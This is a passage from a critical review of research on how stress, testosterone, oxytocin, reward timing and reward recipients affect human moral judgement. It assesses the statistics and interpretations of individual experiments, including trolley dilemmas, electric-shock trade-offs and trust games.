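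Freitas and Osório treat Youssef's and Starcke's findings as similar because utilitarian and altruistic answers both favour well-being, but refusing to push a man off a footbridge is not selfish. Stress could make someone both more reluctant to kill and more willing to help a neighbour, so Youssef and Singer could both be right. Starcke and Singer are harder to reconcile because they asked similar kinds of question. Both results have been explained by the idea that stress makes people rely on intuition, but this explains Starcke's result only if the intuitive response is selfish, and Singer's only if it is helpful. Without other evidence of which is true, the idea is not much use for predicting what stressed people will do.

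The Trier test is also a flawed way to study stress, because mental arithmetic takes up attention. Li, Gao and Zhang (2022), in *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, left the arithmetic out. They told 26 Chinese students that they would have to give a videotaped speech about their own cognitive abilities after answering some moral questions. The speech never took place. Another 27 students spent the same three minutes recalling their last holiday. The stressed students' hearts sped up by about 12 beats a minute, compared with less than one in the other group.

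In six dilemmas where a harmful act would do more good than harm, the stressed students approved of the act 2.9 times on average and the others 4.2 times, a large difference (*d* = 0.89, where *d* is the gap in standard deviations). Li and colleagues added six dilemmas where the act would do more harm than good, which let them estimate deontological and utilitarian tendencies separately. The groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations in the deontological tendency and 0.49 in the utilitarian one, and only the first difference was significant. Li and colleagues conclude that stress strengthened the deontological tendency and left the utilitarian one unchanged, but the two differences are too similar to show that stress affected only one tendency.

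This method also cannot distinguish following a norm from preferring to do nothing. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues describe, researchers combined the Trier test with the CNI model, which can separate the two. Stressed people were both more sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction.

Li and colleagues argue that stress affected moral judgement by making the dilemmas feel more unpleasant, because students who found them more unpleasant also had stronger deontological tendencies. But a student's group accounted for about 64% of the variation in how unpleasant they found the dilemmas, so the data can hardly separate the effect of unpleasant feelings from any other effects of stress.

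None of these experiments shows that cortisol itself changed anyone's answers, because stress has many other effects, such as releasing noradrenaline, which prepares the body for quick action. Lüpken (2025), in *The (In)Stability of Social Preferences*, describes two experiments that used drugs to study cortisol and noradrenaline more directly. When people faced an obvious threat, cortisol made them cooperate more with their own group, and noradrenaline made them more hostile to other groups. In more neutral settings, neither changed how people treated others. The drug experiments measured social behaviour, not moral judgement, but they suggest that the stress studies may disagree partly because a stress hormone's effect depends on the situation in which people decide.

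A man's usual cortisol level may affect his moral decisions in a similarly complicated way. Kossowska and colleagues (2016) measured it in 70 men who did not take a stress test. Men with higher cortisol made more utilitarian decisions if they strongly disliked uncertainty, but only in dilemmas that involved their own group. If they tolerated uncertainty well, they made more deontological decisions, but only in the other dilemmas. With so many ways to divide the data from 70 men, some of these patterns could easily have arisen by chance.

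### Chronic stress

Researchers can't ethically assign people to months of stress, so studies of chronic stress compare people whose stress levels already differ. Most use the Perceived Stress Scale, a questionnaire about the past month with scores from 0 to 40. In 2018, Zhang, Kong and three co-authors divided 197 Chinese undergraduates into a high-stress and a low-stress half. In their CNI model analysis, the high-stress half had a stronger preference for inaction.

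In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed these data with the CAN algorithm instead of the CNI model. The students had rated each action from 1 to 6. When Zou and colleagues reduced the ratings to approval or disapproval, as the original researchers had, more stressed students were slightly less inclined to favour action (r = −0.14, p = 0.046). With the full ratings, the correlation was −0.10 and no longer significant. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that simplifying the data had produced a false positive. But the two correlations are almost the same and happen to fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

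Their replication is more informative. They preregistered it, recording their plan before they collected the data. In 208 Chinese adults, perceived stress had no significant correlation with sensitivity to consequences (−0.08), sensitivity to norms (−0.05) or the tendency to favour action (0.11). The last correlation is in the opposite direction to the original finding, and its plausible range, from about −0.03 to 0.24, excludes the −0.14 from the reanalysis.

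However, the adults were much less stressed than the students, averaging 12.2 on the stress scale (SD 6.8) compared with 26.5. Few of the adults can have been as stressed as a typical student in the first study. The replication is therefore good evidence against an effect of ordinary stress, but it provides little evidence about people under severe stress.

Results differed again in an American survey, *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). People who reported more stress were less sensitive to norms, more sensitive to consequences, and more likely to reason about moral questions in terms of personal interest. The researchers had expected them to be more sensitive to norms or less sensitive to consequences, and to prefer inaction. Because this is a correlation, self-interested people might simply report more stress. The three samples do not support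 a general claim that chronic stress makes people more deontological.

### Natural testosterone levels

Carney and Mason (2010) measured testosterone in the saliva of 117 graduate students and gave them the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Of these students, 105 would divert the trolley, but only 39 would push the man. Those who would push him had slightly more testosterone on average (r = 0.19).

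Arnocky, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Exogenous Testosterone on Men's Moral Decision-Making*, point out several weaknesses in Carney and Mason's study. Carney and Mason took the saliva samples three weeks before asking the questions, and testosterone fluctuates. They used only two dilemmas, always in the same order, and analysed men and women together. Men have far more testosterone than women and tend to give more utilitarian answers, so a mixed sample can show a correlation even if testosterone makes no difference within either sex. When Carney and Mason split their sample by sex, the effect was not significant in men or in women.

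Armbruster and colleagues (2021) tested 71 men and 86 women, grouping the women by whether they had natural menstrual cycles or used hormonal contraceptives. In women with natural cycles, higher testosterone was associated with stronger utilitarian tendencies (r = 0.30). In contraceptive users, testosterone was not significantly related to either utilitarian or deontological tendencies. In men, higher testosterone was associated with weaker deontological tendencies (r = −0.23) but was unrelated to utilitarian ones.

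Many contraceptives lower testosterone, but these results do not show that they remove an effect of it. A significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ, and the correlation in women with natural cycles was only borderline (p = 0.05). The women had also chosen whether to use contraceptives, so the groups may have differed in age, relationships or attitudes.

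People also differ in how their bodies respond to testosterone. Gong and colleagues (2017) studied a gene for the receptor through which testosterone acts. Among 328 women, those with two short copies of one stretch of this gene found utilitarian sacrifices more permissible than those with two long copies (*d* = 0.33). The 111 men in the study showed no such difference. Because a person's genes don't change, even a reliable result of this kind would explain lasting differences between people but not why one person's judgement changes.

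### What happens when people take testosterone

Four trials compared testosterone with a placebo. *Testosterone administration modulates moral judgments* (Montoya and colleagues, 2013) and *Testosterone administration in females modulates moral judgment and patterns of brain activation* (Chen, Decety and colleagues, 2016) each tested 20 young women. Arnocky and colleagues tested 30 men. In these three trials, every participant took both testosterone and the placebo, on different days. In the larger trial described earlier, *Exogenous testosterone increases sensitivity to moral norms in moral dilemma judgements* (Brannon, Carr and colleagues, 2019), 100 people took testosterone and another 100 took the placebo.

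| Trial | Participants | Dose | Utilitarian answers after testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montoya | 20 women | 0.5 mg under the tongue | No overall change |
| Chen | 20 women | 0.5 mg under the tongue | More, but only in personal dilemmas with avoidable harm |
| Arnocky | 30 men | 150 mg of gel on the skin | No overall change |
| Brannon | 116 men and 84 women | 14 mg in the nose | Fewer |

In these studies, harm is avoidable when the victim would survive if you did nothing, as in the footbridge dilemma, and inevitable when the victim would die anyway, as in the crying baby dilemma.

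Arnocky and colleagues gave the men four switch-type and four footbridge-type dilemmas on each test day, about two and a half hours after the gel. In blood samples taken two hours after application, testosterone averaged 6.4 nanograms per millilitre with the real gel and 4.6 with the placebo. The number of utilitarian answers did not change overall, but the effect of testosterone differed significantly between the two types of dilemma (p = 0.039). Utilitarian answers rose slightly in switch-type dilemmas and fell slightly in footbridge-type ones. Neither change was significant on its own, and with so few dilemmas, a few changed answers could have produced the pattern.

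In a trial by Brannon and colleagues, people who took testosterone were less likely to favour a harmful act that would do more good than harm (*d* = 0.37), contrary to the prediction that testosterone would make people more utilitarian. Analysis with the CNI model attributed this to greater sensitivity to norms (*d* = 0.46). Preference for inaction hardly differed between the groups (*d* = 0.02), and the difference in sensitivity to consequences was not significant (*d* = 0.26, p = 0.07). The trial's size, blinding and preregistration make it the best single piece of evidence on testosterone, but with 100 people in each group, the true effect on norm sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

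Before the dose, however, people with naturally high testosterone had been less sensitive to norms, and the difference was almost as large (*d* = 0.44). Both findings can be true, because something that tends to accompany high testosterone could weaken sensitivity to norms even if the hormone itself strengthens it.

UT Austin's *Testosterone has a Complicated Relationship with Moral Reasoning, Study Finds* suggests that traits such as psychopathy could help explain the link between high testosterone and low sensitivity to norms, because people high in psychopathy tend to have both. A rough calculation suggests that psychopathy is not enough on its own. A difference of 0.44 between equal halves of a sample corresponds to a correlation of about −0.21 between testosterone and norm sensitivity. Gawronski and Ng put the correlation between psychopathy and norm sensitivity at −0.45. To explain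 the whole link, psychopathy would need a correlation with testosterone of about 0.48 (0.48 × −0.45 ≈ −0.21), or higher if testosterone itself increases norm sensitivity. Hormone levels rarely correlate so strongly with personality questionnaires, so other traits probably contribute.

The two comparisons also differ in how long the hormone had to act. Someone with naturally high testosterone has lived with it for years, and their body, habits and social life may have adapted to it. A laboratory dose raises the level for some hours. Both effects could therefore be real, but one would not reliably predict the other.

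Experiments on honesty provide some indirect support for Brannon's result. In *Testing the influence of testosterone administration on men's honesty*, Henderson, Thoelen and colleagues (2018) gave 242 men testosterone gel or a placebo, then had each man roll a die in private and paid him the number of dollars he reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular man had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average suggests lying. The testosterone group reported slightly lower numbers, but not significantly so (*d* = −0.17). When Henderson and colleagues combined their data with an earlier experiment on 91 German men, testosterone significantly reduced the reported numbers (*d* = −0.27). The German result may be inflated, because the die roll was one of 11 tasks in that experiment and its result would not have been significant after a correction for all 11. Both experiments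 also measured only lying for money, which is narrower than sensitivity to norms against killing.

### Splitting small samples by finger length

Montoya and colleagues found no overall effect of testosterone, but its effect varied with the ratio of each woman's index finger length to her ring finger length. This ratio is lower on average in men than in women, and some researchers use it as a rough indicator of testosterone exposure before birth. In personal dilemmas with inevitable harm, women with a high ratio tended to become more utilitarian after testosterone, and women with a low ratio tended to become less so. The ratio accounted for 44% of the variation in the hormone's effect, a correlation of about 0.67.

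If that were a real effect, Chen's trial should have found it too, since it used the same dose in the same number of women. Here are the correlations between finger ratio and the change in utilitarian answers after testosterone:

| Type of dilemma | Montoya | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, inevitable harm | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Personal, avoidable harm | None | 0.47 |
| Impersonal | None | −0.52 |
| Not moral | Not reported | −0.48 |

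The correlation for inevitable harm disappeared, and three others appeared, one of them for questions with no moral content. Freitas and Osório's claim that both trials found larger effects in women with high finger ratios holds only if one ignores which dilemmas showed the effect and in which direction. Arnocky and colleagues found no influence of finger ratio in men.

Samples of 20 produce such results easily. As in the small disgust experiments, only large effects can be significant. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach 0.44 in either direction. Dividing the sample into high and low ratios makes the result less reliable, because one or two unusual women can then determine the result for a group of ten. Testing each type of dilemma separately also makes a chance finding more likely. Even if measured perfectly, finger length would be a poor indicator of hormones before birth, because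 many other things affect how fingers grow.

### Testosterone in the scanner

Chen's trial also used fMRI. The women considered scenes in which one person harmed another, either intentionally or by accident. Testosterone raised activity in the amygdala, the anterior insula, the dlPFC and the vmPFC when the harm was intentional, and lowered it in the same areas when the harm was accidental. Chen and colleagues also report weaker functional connectivity between the amygdala and the dlPFC, meaning that activity in the two areas rose and fell together less closely.

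These areas were active in many of the earlier dilemma studies. The results suggest that testosterone may make the brain more sensitive to whether someone meant to cause harm, rather than raising or lowering emotion in general. But concluding from this activity that the women felt more horror at intentional harm would be a reverse inference.

The results also fit poorly with the usual explanation of why testosterone might make people more utilitarian, which is that it weakens their emotional response to a victim, perhaps by reducing activity in the vmPFC. In Chen's trial, vmPFC activity fell only for accidental harm. Activity in both the vmPFC and the amygdala rose for intentional harm, and pushing a man off a footbridge is intentional. If the increases meant a stronger aversion to causing harm, the women should have become less willing to approve of avoidable personal harm, but they became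 more willing. The trial had only 20 women, so either the brain result or the behavioural one could be a false positive.

### Oxytocin and vasopressin

Researchers usually give oxytocin as a nasal spray and wait 35 to 45 minutes before testing. It is uncertain how much reaches the brain this way, and Henderson and colleagues note that several methodological reviews have questioned the whole literature on nasal oxytocin.

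Preckel and colleagues (2014) gave 25 men oxytocin and 23 a placebo. The groups gave utilitarian answers about equally often (*d* = 0.09), but their brain activity differed. Oxytocin reduced the response to morally ambivalent dilemmas in several midline areas and in the orbitofrontal cortex. Preckel and colleagues were studying ambivalence, and one interpretation is that the men felt less torn. The men on oxytocin also accepted sacrifices slightly faster than they rejected them, whereas the men on the placebo did not. These results are a reason not to infer a change in answers from a change in brain activity, or the reverse. Still, a trial this size would reliably detect only a large change in answers, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

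Scheele and colleagues (2014) tested 74 men and 60 women and found that oxytocin had opposite effects on them. In personal dilemmas where the sacrifice would also benefit the participant, men became more willing to approve of it (*d* = 0.58) and women less willing (*d* = 0.65). One proposed explanation is that oxytocin prepares men to defend their offspring and women to care for them. It is hard to see why defending one's children should make a man more willing to kill a stranger to save himself, and an explanation of this kind could fit many other results. The finding matters more than the explanation because, if it is correct, a trial that averaged over men and women could miss both effects.

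A later trial did find an average effect in a mixed sample. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, randomly assigned 180 young adults to oxytocin, vasopressin or a placebo. Vasopressin is a closely related hormone that researchers associate more with aggression. The trial excluded women who were menstruating or taking oral contraceptives, so its results may not apply to them. The researchers analysed data from 162 people after further exclusions for reasons such as technical faults.

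In one task, participants looked at cartoons of one person harming another and imagined doing it themselves. Compared with placebo, oxytocin increased how ashamed (*d* = 0.52) and guilty (*d* = 0.56) they expected to feel about deliberate harm, but not about accidental harm. In another task, they judged whether it was appropriate to harm people in 24 scenarios, eight of them personal dilemmas. Oxytocin lowered approval of harm in the personal dilemmas (*d* = 0.51) but not in impersonal ones.

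The title of the paper claims more than these results support. Vasopressin did not change approval compared with the placebo, but the difference between oxytocin and vasopressin was not significant (p = 0.17), so the trial doesn't establish that the two hormones affect moral judgement differently. The contrast is clearer for guilt and shame, where oxytocin differed significantly from both the placebo and vasopressin. The full title also says that oxytocin reduces willingness to harm "by promoting" guilt and shame. But Zheng and colleagues randomised the hormone, not the emotions, so oxytocin might have affected the emotions and the judgements separately.

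It is also unclear how to combine this trial with Scheele's. Opposite effects of similar size in men and women would have cancelled out in Zheng's sample, which was half men. Perhaps the sexes differ only when the participant would benefit from the sacrifice. Preckel's null result is easier to explain, because a trial of that size could well have missed an effect of 0.5.

Goodyear and colleagues (2015) had 84 men judge offenders in a universe where people have free choice or in one where earlier events determine everything. Men on the placebo held offenders more responsible if they had free choice. Men on oxytocin made no such distinction, mainly because they held the free offenders about 15% less responsible than men on the placebo did. This leniency towards people who had chosen to offend counts against the idea that oxytocin simply makes people stricter about harm, but the result was only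 just significant (p = 0.04).

Four studies looked for links between moral judgement and variants of the gene for the oxytocin receptor. Bernhard and colleagues (2016) tested 25 variants in 274 Americans and found that one was linked to utilitarian answers. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such link in 25 tests. But they found almost the same effect when they tested that variant in another 370 people, which makes the link much more credible. The evidence on another variant is less consistent. Walter and colleagues linked it to how strictly people judge accidental harm, and Shang and colleagues linked it to more prosocial judgements, but Palumbo and colleagues found no link with answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

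### Giving electric shocks for money

Most of these experiments asked about imaginary deaths, but Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, used real electric shocks. Participants repeatedly chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. They always received the money themselves, but the shocks went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. Earlier experiments had found that people demand more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, a preference researchers call hyperaltruistic.

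Zhang and colleagues describe the choices with a simple equation. The value of choosing the more painful option is

(1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*,

where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the extra shock and κ measures how much the person minds the shock compared with the money. A person with κ = 0.4 would accept 10 extra units of shock for anything over 6.7 units of money. With κ = 0.5, the price rises to 10. Someone whose κ is 0.4 for their own pain and 0.5 for a stranger's is therefore hyperaltruistic.

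In the first experiment, 80 people made 240 choices each, half between gaining more or less money and half between losing more or less. When they stood to gain, people were hyperaltruistic, meaning they were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves. When they were trying to avoid a loss, they treated the stranger's pain much like their own, even though the change from gains to losses had nothing to do with the stranger.

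A preregistered second experiment tested 46 people, each of whom took oxytocin in one session and a placebo in the other. The preference again appeared only for gains when people took the placebo, but it appeared for both gains and losses when they took oxytocin. People on oxytocin were also more likely to describe the task as harming others rather than helping them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this way of seeing the task explains the change, but they measured it and did not manipulate it, as was also the case with guilt in Zheng's trial.

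*eLife* published the paper with an assessment in which its editors and reviewers call the findings "valuable" and the methods "solid". On the journal's fixed scales, these rank below "important" and "convincing". The editors and reviewers also ask for better framing and more precise definitions of the key concepts.

A "hyperaltruistic" preference is a difference between how people treat a stranger and how they treat themselves, so it can increase without anyone treating the stranger better. Oxytocin also had a large overall effect (p < 0.001), making people choose the *more* painful option more often. Suppose that, when facing losses, a person on the placebo has a κ of 0.40 for both kinds of pain, and that oxytocin lowers it to 0.30 for their own pain and 0.37 for the stranger's. The hyperaltruistic preference returns because the stranger's pain now counts for more than their own, but the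 price at which they would give the stranger 10 extra units of shock drops from 6.7 to 5.9.

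## Rewards, their timing and who receives them

In the shock experiments, the money always went to the person choosing, and soon. In ordinary life a reward may be years away or go to somebody else, and either can change what people are willing to do for it. Most of the evidence on this concerns moral choices, not moral judgements. Someone may give in to a reward more easily in one condition than in another and still judge the act equally wrong in both.

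### How delay reduces value

Temporal discounting means valuing an outcome less the later it arrives. As Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein note in a review, researchers long assumed that people discount at a constant rate. If each day of waiting takes 5% off a reward's value, a reward of 80 in ten days is worth 47.9 today, so you would rather have 50 now. If both rewards come a month later, both values shrink by the same factor and you still prefer the 50.

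People often don't behave like this. Decision Science News (2005) gives the example of someone who would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would take $11 in a year and a day over $10 in a year. Hyperbolic discounting describes such choices better. Its formula is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the present value of the reward, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Take a woman with a k of 0.1 per day. To her, 50 now is worth 50, and 80 in ten days is worth 80/2 = 40, so she takes the 50. Now add thirty days to both. The 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 80 is worth 80/5 = 16, so she prefers to wait for the 80. Her preference flips when the smaller reward is just under seven days away, at which point both are worth 30. If nothing commits her to waiting, she will plan to take the 80 and change her mind in the last week.

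The same rule, with the same k, produces both of her answers, so the reversal does not require any change in how she values money or time.

Predicting moral temptation from the formula requires a further assumption about how delay affects her reluctance to lie. Suppose lying bothers her enough that she would do it only for a reward with a present value above 30. She would lie for 50 now but not for 50 in ten days, which has a present value of only 25. But if she is bothered by the guilt she will feel when the reward arrives, delay also reduces how much that guilt matters to her now, and she may lie in both cases.

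### One value signal or two

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, proposed that preferences reverse because two brain systems value rewards differently. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they scanned 14 volunteers who chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, sometimes having to wait two to six weeks for a larger one. Limbic areas connected with the midbrain dopamine system were more active when one certificate was available immediately. Lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal areas were equally active whatever the delay. When people chose the later reward, these areas were more active relative to the limbic ones. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the result to thirsty people choosing between amounts of juice or water available minutes apart.

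This resembles the dual-process account of moral judgement, with an impatient system in place of the emotional one. Jonathan Cohen co-wrote both McClure's paper and Greene's first study of moral dilemmas, which helps explain the resemblance.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) disagreed. They scanned ten people choosing between $20 now and a larger amount later. The immediate offer stayed the same, so only the delayed offer varied in value from trial to trial. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* summarises their result as evidence that the brain explicitly represents how much a potential reward is worth to the person. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, cite the study among those that found this signal in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum (a reward area deep in the brain) and the posterior cingulate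 cortex.

A single value signal can also explain McClure's main result. With a k of 0.1, $20 in two weeks is worth only $8.33 now. An area that only tracked value would therefore be more active whenever an immediate reward was on offer, and would look like a special system for immediate rewards. It is harder to explain why activity in these areas followed the value of a delayed reward if they responded only to immediate ones.

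The samples of ten and 14 people were very small, but pooled data also support a single signal. In the meta-analysis *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, choosing the smaller, sooner reward and assigning a higher subjective value activated largely overlapping areas, including the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. No area was consistently more active when people chose to wait. The lateral prefrontal cortex may still matter, and the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reports no agreement on what each region contributes. Still, researchers studying money and those studying moral dilemmas have both moved from models in which two systems compete for control to models in which several influences combine into one value.

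### A favour for the prosecutor, in days or in years

Yun, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Electrophysiological Mechanisms Underlying Time-Dependent Assessments in Moral Decision-Making*, examined whether time affects a moral choice. They tested 25 Korean students and analysed the data from 22. Each student imagined being a personnel manager whose chief executive is under investigation for embezzlement. The chief prosecutor is a close friend, and his poorly qualified son has applied for a job. If the manager hires the son, the investigation will go in the chief executive's favour and the manager will become managing director. If the manager turns him down, the manager will miss the promotion and the chief executive will go to prison. The screen then showed a deadline of one, two or three days or years for the decision.

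The students hired the son 42% of the time when the deadline was days away and 32% when it was years away. They also took longer to answer with the near deadline (2.5 seconds versus 1.9). The medial frontal negativity, which Yun and colleagues treat as a possible sign of moral conflict, did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but the LPP did. Between 400 and 600 ms after the choice appeared, the voltage over the front of the head averaged 2.03 microvolts for the near deadline and 0.12 for the distant one. Yun and colleagues conclude that people discount moral outcomes in the distant future, and that a near deadline motivates them to pursue their own interests.

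The behavioural result depends on very few answers. Each student saw three near and three distant deadlines. If nobody missed a trial, there were 66 choices in each condition, and the students hired the son about 28 times when the deadline was near and 21 times when it was distant. Yun and colleagues report a *t* value of 4.11 for this difference of seven answers, which such data can't produce. The highest possible value is 3.13, which would require seven students to hire the son one extra time when the deadline was near and the other 15 to hire him equally often in both conditions. If ten students hired him one extra time when the deadline was near and three hired him one extra time when it was distant, *t* would be 2.08, right at the threshold of significance.

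Those choices also all came from one story. A student who reads about the same prosecutor six times, with only the deadline changing, can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the small number of trials.

A larger problem is that the experiment varied when the decision was due, whereas the discounting formula depends on when the reward arrives. The promotion presumably follows the decision, so a later deadline would delay it too. But three years also leave time to find a way to avoid both corruption and prison, and a decision due tomorrow feels more pressing. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the need to decide as more imminent in the near condition (4.87) than in the distant one (1.87), so urgency alone might explain why the results differed between the two conditions.

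Yun and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that people discount future losses less steeply than future gains. They argue that distant losses therefore get more attention, which leads people to the moral option. But in the experiment's story, the moral option is the one that brings the losses. If those losses keep most of their weight over the years while the gain from hiring the son fades, refusing should look worse. A simpler explanation would be that the promotion and the prison sentence both matter less when they are far off, while the unfairness to the other applicants matters as much as ever. The experiment did not measure how unfair the students thought hiring the son would be.

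The LPP result is weaker still. The statistical test compared the near deadline, the distant deadline and the blank interval between trials, where the amplitude averaged −0.38 microvolts. A significant result shows only that at least two of these differ, and that difference could be between making a decision and waiting for the next one. Yun and colleagues say that follow-up comparisons confirmed a larger LPP for the near deadline, but they give no p-value for near against distant. They also chose the time windows after seeing where the conditions diverged.

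Averaging only three trials also leaves a lot of noise. If background activity is 20 microvolts, as assumed earlier, each person's average would still contain about 11.5 microvolts of noise. Averaging over 22 people would reduce that to about 2.5 microvolts. Using a 200 ms window and 14 electrodes lowers it further, but the difference of interest is only 1.9 microvolts.

Shortly before the key press, the frontal voltage was again more positive for the near deadline, which Yun and colleagues interpret as a larger readiness potential. But a readiness potential is normally negative, so a more positive voltage would suggest a smaller one. Their reference electrode sat close to where the readiness potential is usually strong, which might have reversed the sign. If so, the result depends on where they placed that electrode.

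### Distant wrongs and later donations

More studies have addressed this question using behavioural measures alone, without brain recordings. In two papers from 2009, Jens Agerström and Fredrik Björklund reported that people judge morally questionable behaviour more harshly, and have stronger intentions to help others, when the events are in the distant future. The effect depended on how strongly people held the relevant values. The usual explanation is construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as principles, and about near events in concrete detail. For example, someone might think of a lie next year simply as dishonest, but think of a lie tomorrow in terms of a particular colleague and an awkward conversation.

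Tal Eyal and colleagues reported in 2008 that distance makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly and good deeds more favourably, which would support Yun's result if it were reliable. Han Gong and Douglas Medin (2012) repeated and varied those experiments and came to the opposite conclusion. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) then ran four larger replications to settle the matter. They found no systematic effect of distance in time. Making people think abstractly had the reverse of the predicted effect, as in Gong and Medin's work, and only *social* distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues had reported. The claim that people judge distant wrongs more harshly therefore has little support left.

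The evidence about what people *do* is better. James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia found that people give to charity more readily when they decide now but pay later. Discounting can explain this without any change in moral judgement. Suppose agreeing to donate 20 gives you an immediate pleasant feeling worth 15. If you must pay today, the cost of 20 is too high. If you pay in a week and your k is 0.1, the cost is equivalent to only 20/1.7 = 11.8 today, so you agree. When the payment is due, the cost is 20 again and you have already had the pleasant feeling.

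On this account, people should often break such promises if they can. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia studied pledges that donors could take back, starting from the premise that donors often do. A survey that asked only about future donations would therefore overstate how much people give. The same difference between planning and acting makes it harder to infer what people value from what they choose.

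### Tainted money for oneself or for a charity

The effect of a reward's timing can depend on who receives it. In *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, the ventral striatum and several areas in the middle of the frontal lobes were more active when people chose for themselves and one option paid out today. If an immediate reward appeals mainly to the person who will receive it, people might judge dirty money more strictly when it goes to somebody else.

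Qu, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying immoral decisions benefiting self or others*. They scanned people who decided whether to accept offers that paid money to a morally bad cause as well as to a beneficiary, which was either the participant or a charity. Qu, Bénistant and Dreher (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning*, explain the model behind the analysis. In simplified form, the value of accepting an offer is

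V = aG − bC,

where G is the money for the beneficiary, C is the money for the bad cause, and a and b are the weights that the person gives to each. Both weights can differ between the two beneficiaries.

People accepted tainted money more readily for themselves than for the charity, mainly because the payment to the bad cause bothered them less when they were the ones who profited (a smaller b), rather than because they cared more about their own money (a larger a). For example, an offer might give 10 to the beneficiary and 10 to the bad cause, with a equal to 1. If b is 0.8 when you profit and 1.2 when the charity does, the offer is worth +2 to you in the first case and −2 in the second.

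Qu, Hu and colleagues describe this as people devaluing the moral cost when their own interests are at stake. But people may instead have been unusually strict about the charity and no more lenient than usual about themselves, since a donation to a children's hospital seems to lose much of its point if it comes with a payment to something vile. The choices show only the difference between the two weights, and the experiment had no neutral beneficiary for comparison.

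The result can be reconciled with the shock experiments, in which people demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, because those experiments varied who was harmed and this one varied who profited. A person could be careful with a stranger's pain and still find excuses for an offer because they would profit from it.

In the scanner, vmPFC activity tracked the overall value of the offer regardless of who benefited. When people decided about profits for themselves, this activity was also more closely coupled with areas involved in thinking about other people's minds. Interpreting that coupling as self-justification would be a reverse inference, meaning that it infers a mental process from brain activity alone.

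### Changing principles when it pays

People can excuse themselves by caring less about a moral concern or by choosing whichever principle is less demanding. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) designed a game to detect the second kind of excuse.

An investor has 10 tokens and sends some of them to a trustee. The investor believes that the experimenter always multiplies the tokens by four. In fact the experimenter multiplies them by two on a quarter of the trials and by six on another quarter, and only the trustee knows this. The trustee then returns as many tokens as he likes. A trustee who hates to disappoint people (guilt aversion) returns what the investor expects. A trustee who wants an equal split (inequity aversion) returns half of what there really is. A moral opportunist follows whichever principle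 is cheaper on that trial. If the investor sends all 10 tokens, the trustees return these amounts:

| Multiplier | Trustee receives | Guilt-averse | Inequity-averse | Opportunist | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ×4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| ×6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average kept per trial | | 20 | 20 | 22.5 | 40 |

The ordinary version of the game has only the middle row, where the first three types of trustee look identical.

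Van Baar and colleagues describe all four with one equation, in which the trustee maximises

U = Θ × (share kept) − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ).

Θ measures greed. Guilt grows with the shortfall from what the investor expects, and inequity with the distance from an equal split. Because of the "min", only the smaller of the two terms counts. Φ makes a person lean consistently towards one principle, and when it is zero the person is an opportunist. Suppose an opportunist returns 20 out of 60, exactly what the investor expected. The split is unequal, but the guilt term is zero, so the inequity has no effect on the total.

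Of 57 people in the scanner, 24 were mainly inequity-averse, 21 were opportunists, seven were greedy and five were guilt-averse. A replication with 102 people outside the scanner found similar proportions. Opportunists followed whichever moral rule let them keep more money, but they gained little by it. In the table, opportunism earns 2.5 tokens more per trial than following one rule consistently, and 17.5 fewer than greed.

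The three moral types made the same choices on the ×4 trials, but their patterns of brain activity differed. Van Baar and colleagues then checked whether opportunists' brain activity changed when they switched moral principles. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, activity was closer to that of guilt-averse people on ×6 trials and to that of inequity-averse people on ×2 trials.

However, the guilt-averse pattern came from only five people. In the areas specific to guilt aversion, the opportunists resembled the guilt-averse group on both kinds of trial, though somewhat more on the ×6 trials. On the ×6 trials, the opportunists also returned and kept the same amounts as the guilt-averse group, so part of the similarity may come from making the same choice rather than sharing a motive. The comparison on ×4 trials avoids this problem, but opportunists by definition don't switch on those trials.

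In Medical Xpress' *New study shows how your moral behavior may change* (2019), co-author Luke Chang concludes that "the moral rules we thought we'd always follow are actually quite malleable", and suggests that this matters for how people behave in war. A game with tokens can't support the claim about war. The rules are malleable, but it isn't clear that the people are. An opportunist's behaviour is as predictable as anyone else's once you know that he returns the smaller of the fair amount and the expected amount. In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) gave 94 people the original game and a version with multipliers of four, six and eight. Seventy-four fell into the same category both times, and the greed parameter correlated at 0.95 between the versions.

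### Do lives and money share a scale?

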